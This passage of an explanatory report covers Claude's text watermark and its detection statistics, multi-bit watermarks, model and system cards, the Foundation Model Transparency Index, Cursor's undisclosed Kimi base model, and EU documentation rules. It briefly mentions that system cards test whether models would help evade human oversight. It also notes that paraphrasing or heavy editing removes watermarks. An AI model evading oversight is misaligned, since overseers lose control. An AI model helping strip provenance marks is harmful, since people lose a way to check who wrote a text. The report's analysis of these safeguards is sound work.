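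Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $m$ is the number of rounds, and $g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$ with seed $r_t$. In unmarked text, scores of 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the average should be close to 0.5. Marked text should have a higher average because tokens that score 1 tend to win. The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's prompt.

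This kind of watermark has to be added while the model generates the text. The developer of the consultant's writing app doesn't control the host that runs Llama, so they would need a host that adds a watermark or software that alters the finished text.

### Why short or factual text gives weak evidence

A simpler, one-round watermark shows why length matters. With the probabilities above, the two candidate words differ 62% of the time. When they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both words score 0, so its chance of scoring 1 is 75%. When they are the same, the chance is 50%. Overall, a marked token scores 1 about 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an unmarked one.

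If every token offered a choice like this, typical marked texts would give these results:

| Length | Tokens scoring 1 | Chance of a result at least that high in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 13 | 13% |
| 50 tokens | 33 | 1.6% |
| 200 tokens | 131 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

A model often has almost no choice of the next token. Anthropic notes that only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the winner scores 1 only about 50.5% of the time. Two hundred such tokens would contain about 101 ones instead of 100, which is too small a difference to be useful evidence. Computer code has the same problem, since changing a word often breaks the program.

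Each extra round adds evidence per token, but less than the round before. Dathathri and colleagues also point out that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, which leaves less room for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that six older models may not reliably produce the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings.

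Editing weakens the mark because each token's scores depend on the four tokens before it. If someone replaces a random tenth of the tokens, only about 59% of positions ($0.9^5$) keep both their original token and the original four before it. A long text could still give a clear result, but a complete rewrite would remove the mark.

### What a detected mark says about Claude

Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate the likelihood that a text "was partly written by Claude." A positive result doesn't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A person's own article will also carry the mark if Claude translated it, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of press officers who use Claude to tidy up a release they wrote themselves. Anthropic says light proofreading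 may leave too few of Claude's words to detect.

The result also doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text. Anthropic lists 19 models with the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Its published material describes one test for Claude as a whole and mentions no separate key or result for each model. When a safeguard passes a Fable user's request to Opus, the detector can't show which model answered, because both leave a Claude watermark.

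The detector also cannot identify another company's model. Gemini's watermark depends on Google's key, so Anthropic's detector could not distinguish a marked Gemini text from any other text without Claude's mark. A negative result could mean that a person or another model wrote the text, or that Claude wrote it and someone rewrote it.

The watermark could still help audit resellers. If a shadow API sells "Claude" and several long, unedited answers have no mark, the reseller is probably using another company's model. The test wouldn't catch a reseller that supplies Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, in place of Claude Opus.

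#### Who can use the detector

Few people can run this test. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers watermark detection as a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some companies that need to check their own Claude output under the Act also have access. The consultant's client would probably have to ask one of these organisations for help. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker for Content Credentials, but it works only on files.

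The Code allows this restriction because text watermarks can produce misleading results, and requires companies to lift it once more reliable methods become standard. The restriction protects people from false accusations by teachers or employers who misread a weak result. It also means a writer accused of using Claude can't easily check the evidence.

### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

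Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn it off. Many writers objected. John Gruber argues in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so choosing "grey" over "overcast" because of a secret key serves someone other than the reader. He concludes that the method must sometimes replace the best word with a worse one.

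Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, replies that unmarked models don't always pick the best word either. If Claude gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%, users will get "grey" a fifth of the time with or without the watermark. The arithmetic for one round supports this:

| Scores | How often | Chance of "grey" |
|---|---|---|
| "grey" 1, "overcast" 0 | 25% | 36% |
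| Both the same | 50% | 20% |
| "grey" 0, "overcast" 1 | 25% | 4% |
| Average | | 20% |

Gruber is right that the key changes the odds at a particular point in a sentence. But it raises them as much as it lowers them, so the average stays at 20%. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates DeepMind's general result for any number of rounds with two candidates per match:

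$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[p_{\text{wm}}(x\mid r)\right]=p(x)$$

Averaged over all seeds $r$, the watermarked model chooses token $x$ exactly as often as the original model does. Gruber's objection to arbitrary word choice therefore applies equally to ordinary random sampling, which chatbots used long before watermarks.

The guarantee holds only if two candidates compete in each match. Adding more strengthens the watermark but distorts the text. Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of randomness, which suggests that it uses pairs, but outsiders can't confirm this. Even with pairs, Dathathri and colleagues found that separate answers to the same prompt become less varied, because the same four tokens always produce the same seed. Someone who asks for a slogan in ten separate chats might get fewer different ideas.

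#### Tests with readers

DeepMind compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Gruber objects that nobody clicks thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. His objection is fair, because the ratings can reveal obvious faults but not slightly weaker prose.

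In DeepMind's second, more sensitive test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other measures. But the answers came from Gemma 7B, a small model, and the questions asked for explanations rather than literary writing. Anthropic says its tests on Claude found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement gives no figures.

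The mathematics and the tests suggest that the watermark does little or no harm to a single answer. A blind comparison of Claude's prose by professional editors would test Gruber's claim better than more thumbs-up ratings would.

### Could a watermark carry a version number?

SynthID-Text is a "zero-bit" watermark, meaning it is either present or absent and carries no message. Multi-bit watermarks add a short message. Five bits can represent 32 values, enough to give each of the 19 Claude models on Anthropic's list its own, and eight bits can represent 256.

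*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that gives every token a separate score of 0 or 1 for each bit of the message. If a bit is 0, the software swaps the 0s and 1s in the scores for that bit. It then favours tokens with high total scores. To read the message, a decoder takes a majority vote for each bit over the whole text.

In their tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the best three methods recovered an entire 8-bit message from 96% to 98% of answers, which were 250 to 350 tokens long. A few paragraphs could therefore carry a version number. These settings allowed the watermark to change the writing somewhat. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another model, could rise from 3.15 without a watermark to as much as 4. The researchers also describe a version based on SynthID-Text that avoids this distortion on average.

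Longer messages are much harder to recover. The researchers' method recovered whole 32-bit messages only 17.3% of the time at settings that lowered scores by less than 9 percentage points on each of four standard tests. It recovered almost none in full after 10% of the words were deleted or replaced, and after paraphrasing, the decoder did no better than guessing. A shorter version number should survive light editing better, but it probably would not survive paraphrasing.

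Adding a message also makes it harder to tell whether a text has a watermark. A simple decoder will produce a version number even from a text a person wrote. To prevent this, a company can use some of the bits as a check. If five of eight bits hold the version, the other three will still match by chance in one in eight unmarked texts, so the company would need a separate test for the watermark or a longer message.

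#### A separate key for each model

A company could also give every model its own key and test a text against all of them. Cycle-Shift, which did best with eight bits in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, works similarly. Each added bit doubles the number of possibilities to check, but a company with 19 models would need only 19 checks.

Testing a text against more keys produces more false alarms. If each of 19 independent tests wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, about 17% of those texts will match at least one key. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.05% brings the total back to 1%. By a rough calculation, the detector would then need 1.5 to 2 times as much text. This seems workable for identifying the model that wrote a long report, but of little use for an email.

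A watermark identifying the model would reveal nothing about the user, but the same technique could encode a user ID. Anthropic says its current watermark contains no information about users, organisations or chats. If Anthropic introduced a multi-bit watermark, outsiders without the key couldn't check what the extra bits contained.

#### Keeping a log instead

The most direct way to record the version is to store each answer in a log with the name of the model that wrote it. The company could then search the log for a passage and find the exact snapshot, even if the passage was too short or too factual for a watermark. It could also trace a lightly edited report if some sentences were unchanged.

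A log of answers puts privacy at risk because it keeps them all in one place, including any details from a medical letter or an unannounced business deal. Goedecke points out that a company that wanted to trace its users would find it easier to store their answers secretly than to encode their identities in a watermark.

The Code allows logging only as a supplement to other marks. Signatories that use it must limit it to outputs, give users control over what is stored and for how long, and delete the records once they have served their purpose. These rules reduce the risk but make the log less useful for tracing a report a year later.

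When a report is a PDF, the file's metadata could hold the model identifier, with no need for a log or a more complicated watermark. The Code already permits this. According to Anthropic, the credential Claude attaches to a file shows only that Claude was involved.

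## Model cards and other documentation

People who know which model wrote a text, or which one an endpoint runs, still need reliable information about that model. Developers provide it mainly in model cards and system cards, which are longer reports on a model and the safeguards around it. Recent system cards cover dangerous behaviour at length but include much less information that would help someone choose a model for an ordinary job.

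### The model card as first proposed

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted developers to explain which uses a model suited and to discourage the rest. Their card has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence and a contact for questions |
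| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups and conditions |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
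| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice |

According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a model card's out-of-scope uses should include those that people could easily confuse with the intended ones. For example, a model that summarises news well might look suitable for medical letters.

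Separate results for each factor matter because an average can hide a weak spot. If a model summarises 95% of English letters correctly but only 70% of Spanish ones, its overall score on a test set that is 90% English and 10% Spanish is 92.5%. That figure would mislead a clinic whose patients write in Spanish.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. Each program did one narrow job, so a developer could list its uses and test it on the groups most likely to be affected. A general language model has far too many uses for a developer to do the same.

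On Hugging Face, the model card is the page visitors see when they open a model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined these cards in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Someone choosing a model would usually need the limitations and evaluation sections most. The study measured whether developers had filled in each section, not whether the contents were accurate.

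### How system cards came to focus on safety

OpenAI published a short model card for GPT-2 in 2019. For GPT-4, in March 2023, it published a much longer system card describing the model's risks and the steps it had taken to reduce them. Companies then adopted policies that committed them to test for severe risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, commits it to evaluate its models for catastrophic risks and publish the findings. California and the EU have since added legal requirements.

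Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 190 pages of results. Around 125 cover dangerous capabilities, misuse and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 27 cover the model's own welfare, and 40 cover its ordinary capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar balance, with about two pages on health and about 50 on alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

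A good argument for this balance is that a clinic can test a model on its own letters but can't easily find out whether the model would help someone make a weapon or evade human oversight. The drawback is that a buyer may read 200 pages and still not know whether the model suits the job.

### A clinic's questions

Suppose a clinic wants to use Claude Fable to summarise patients' letters in Spanish. The card for Fable 5.1 dates from September 1, 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with a new card, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports no meaningful differences in its training section. The clinic would also need the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for the data rules and Anthropic's launch announcement for the price.

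| The clinic's question | Published information |
|---|---|
| Does Fable work well in Spanish? | "Output quality varies by language", plus scores on two multilingual tests |
| Is it good at medical tasks? | Scores on two versions of HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions |
| Does it invent facts? | It is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs, but more willing than Mythos 5 to risk a wrong answer from memory |
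| Will Fable itself answer? | Usually, but safeguards send some biology and cybersecurity requests to weaker models |
| Which version did Anthropic test? | The final snapshot of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, unless the card specifies another |
| Does Anthropic keep the letters? | Yes, Fable models require 30 days' retention for safety monitoring |
| What does a summary cost? | About 2.4 cents with Fable 5.2 for a 1,500-token letter and a 300-token summary, plus any reasoning tokens |

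No heading in the card's capabilities chapter mentions summarising letters. The two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, are multiple-choice, and MILU covers Indian languages. A model could answer such questions well in Spanish and still drop the "no" from a sentence saying that a patient is not allergic to penicillin.

The clinic therefore has to run its own trial, and rare mistakes require a large one. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ letters is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $p$ after a trial with no serious errors, the clinic needs

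$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a rate of 1%, that means about 300 letters. A trial of 40 letters without a serious error would rule out only rates above about 7%.

#### Whether the tested snapshot is the one customers get

Anthropic's statement about final snapshots is useful because developers also test versions from earlier in training. But for several parts of the card, including the standard safety tests, Anthropic used Mythos, which the clinic can't buy. Anthropic marks whether it tested Mythos or Fable. The two have the same weights, so results from Mythos are a good guide to what Fable can do when no safeguard intervenes.

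A model's behaviour also depends on the product around it. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A clinic that built its own tool through the API would have to write its own system prompt, and the same snapshot could behave differently there.

Even the labels in a model card can be wrong at first. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level (a setting for how much work the model does) at which Fable had performed best on one test. Anthropic listed these corrections at the front of the card so that readers with an old copy could find them.

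A buyer who compares scores from two model cards may be comparing different snapshots under one model name. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Some products have no card that covers them. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

A card's change log may also record only changes to the card itself, not to the model. For example, the entries OpenAI added to the GPT-6 Astra card on September 9 concern the card's descriptions of alignment tests. A customer has to check release notes and support pages to learn about a repaired image bug or a stricter safety classifier.

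*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that would bring more of this information together. It combines a report on a model's tests with information about the benchmarks and a log of each run, including prompts, answers, scores and settings. Different readers would see different views of the same record. The clinic could start with a short explanation, while a researcher could check which settings produced a score. But the format is voluntary and permissive, and it can't include a result for Spanish letters if nobody has run the test.

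### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items covering how a company built its main model, the model's properties, and its release and use.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* covers 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The method rewards disclosure rather than quality, so a company can earn a point by publishing a poor result.

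The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed the items and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that every company became more secretive. The two lowest scores explain only part of the fall, since the average without them would still have been about 45.

Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people used the models after release. The clinic would therefore struggle to learn from public documents how often other clinics use a model for similar work, or with what results.

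The index's first edition also included items on whether a company disclosed a versioning system, a change log and a policy for retiring models. A buyer worried about drift would learn more from a company's results on such items than from its total score. But those results go out of date quickly. The 2025 edition assessed OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4, all of which had newer successors by late 2026.

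Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may demand more documentation, but four companies are too few to establish why they scored higher.

### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

A document can accurately describe a product's performance and still omit where the underlying model came from. When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't disclose that the model was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

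Cursor confirmed this within days. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users had spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Cursor had a commercial licence through the hosting company Fireworks, so the omission was a failure of disclosure, not evidence of unauthorised use of the weights. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, acknowledged that the company should have named Kimi at launch.

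Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. eWeek reports this as a share of all the computing, while The Decoder reports it as a share of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text or code. Either way, Cursor did a lot of its own training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company trained Kimi's weights further on a large dataset of code, then trained the model to work with Cursor's tools. Cursor published this method in a paper and used it again for Composer 2.5.

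Composer 2 therefore differed from its base model, Kimi K2.5, and had different benchmark results. A programmer who cared only about performance could reasonably rely on tests of Composer 2. But the base model still matters to a customer whose security rules restrict Chinese models, or to a researcher who wants to compare independent models. Because Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 may share mistakes, their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence that it is correct than agreement between unrelated models would be.

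When a product uses Kimi's weights, whether Moonshot can see customers' code depends on who runs the servers, which a buyer has to check separately.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. This duty is separate from the duty to mark AI-generated content, and different readers get different information:

| Document | Who can see it | Main contents |
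|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training process, data, computing power and energy use |
| Information for developers | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Intended tasks, permitted uses, input and output formats, and technical requirements |
| Summary of training content | The public | The model's name, any models it derives from, and a general description of its training data |

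The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form that covers the contents of the first two documents. The form has fields for the model's unique name, a list of its public versions, and the names of any earlier models from which the developer made it. It also has a field for evidence of authenticity where available, such as a hash of the weights or the address of an endpoint. Signatories promise to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. Before the Act became law, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposed combining regulation with model cards, with separate cards for models and data.

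The form would contain answers to several of the identity questions in this case, but the clinic probably couldn't see it. A clinic that only subscribes to Claude is a user of the product, but if it built its own system through the API, it might qualify for the information Anthropic gives to developers. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require them to.

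OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less precise about versions. Its field for versioned names contains only "GPT-6 Astra", with no dated snapshot. OpenAI states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, and that the information about training data also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. Readers therefore can't use the summary to tell one release from the next.

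#### When a modified model needs its own documentation

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if its added training uses more than a third of the original's computing power. Taking Robinson's estimate as a share of all the computing, the ratio for Composer 2 is

$$\frac{C_{\text{added}}}{C_{\text{base}}}=\frac{0.75}{0.25}=3$$

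This is nine times the threshold. If the rules applied to Composer 2, Cursor would have to publish a training summary with a field for the models Composer 2 derives from. But Cursor could argue that a model trained for coding is not general-purpose. A company that made only small changes to Kimi would fall below the threshold, so the rules could exclude the products that most resemble their base models.

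### Parts lists for software and models

Software companies use machine-readable parts lists, called bills of materials, to track the components in a program. If someone finds a security flaw in one component, a company can search its lists for every product that contains it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models.

In CycloneDX, a model's entry can include a model card and a "pedigree", which lists the model's ancestors, descendants and variants. SPDX can link a model to its training data, its test data and the model it descends from. A list for Composer 2 could name Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor and give a hash of the weights that Cursor started from. A customer's software could then flag the product if Moonshot reported a fault in those weights.

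On Hugging Face, a developer can name a base model in the model card's metadata and say how the new model was derived from it, for example by quantization or further training. The site uses this information to show how models are related.

All these records depend on the developer's honesty. Even if every hash matches, the list may leave out an ancestor model. Fingerprints sometimes expose an omission, as with the match between Writer's Palmyra X5 and Qwen3, but extensive further training can hide a model's base.

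### Why companies withhold details

Competition is the most common reason for withholding details about a model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also did not publish Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods.

A detailed training recipe could help a rival, so companies have an interest in keeping it private. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose much more and stay in business, but IBM has less to lose because it doesn't compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for the most capable model. Competition is a much weaker reason for withholding a snapshot's date, a list of changes or a test score in Spanish, because these details reveal little about how to train a model, and customers need them.

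Safety also justifies some secrecy, because a precise description of how a classifier recognises dangerous requests would help people get around it. Anthropic could still publish how often its safeguards interrupt requests from clinics. This would help a clinic decide whether to buy Fable without revealing how the classifier works.

A detailed list of training data sources could help copyright holders sue. As a compromise, the EU's public summary describes the data in general terms without listing individual works.

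A company may also leave its base model unnamed so that customers see the product as its own. The Decoder describes building a model as a strategic necessity for Cursor, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Cursor did not give this as its reason for omitting Kimi. Naming Kimi in the launch announcement would have done Cursor little harm, since outsiders quickly found out anyway.

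Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* argues that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, because the industry as a whole has no strong incentive to disclose. Large customers can create that incentive by requiring documentation in their contracts. A hospital group could require a supplier to name the base model, give notice before changing the snapshot and share test results in Spanish under a confidentiality agreement. A small clinic with a monthly subscription lacks that bargaining power and has to rely on what the supplier publishes.
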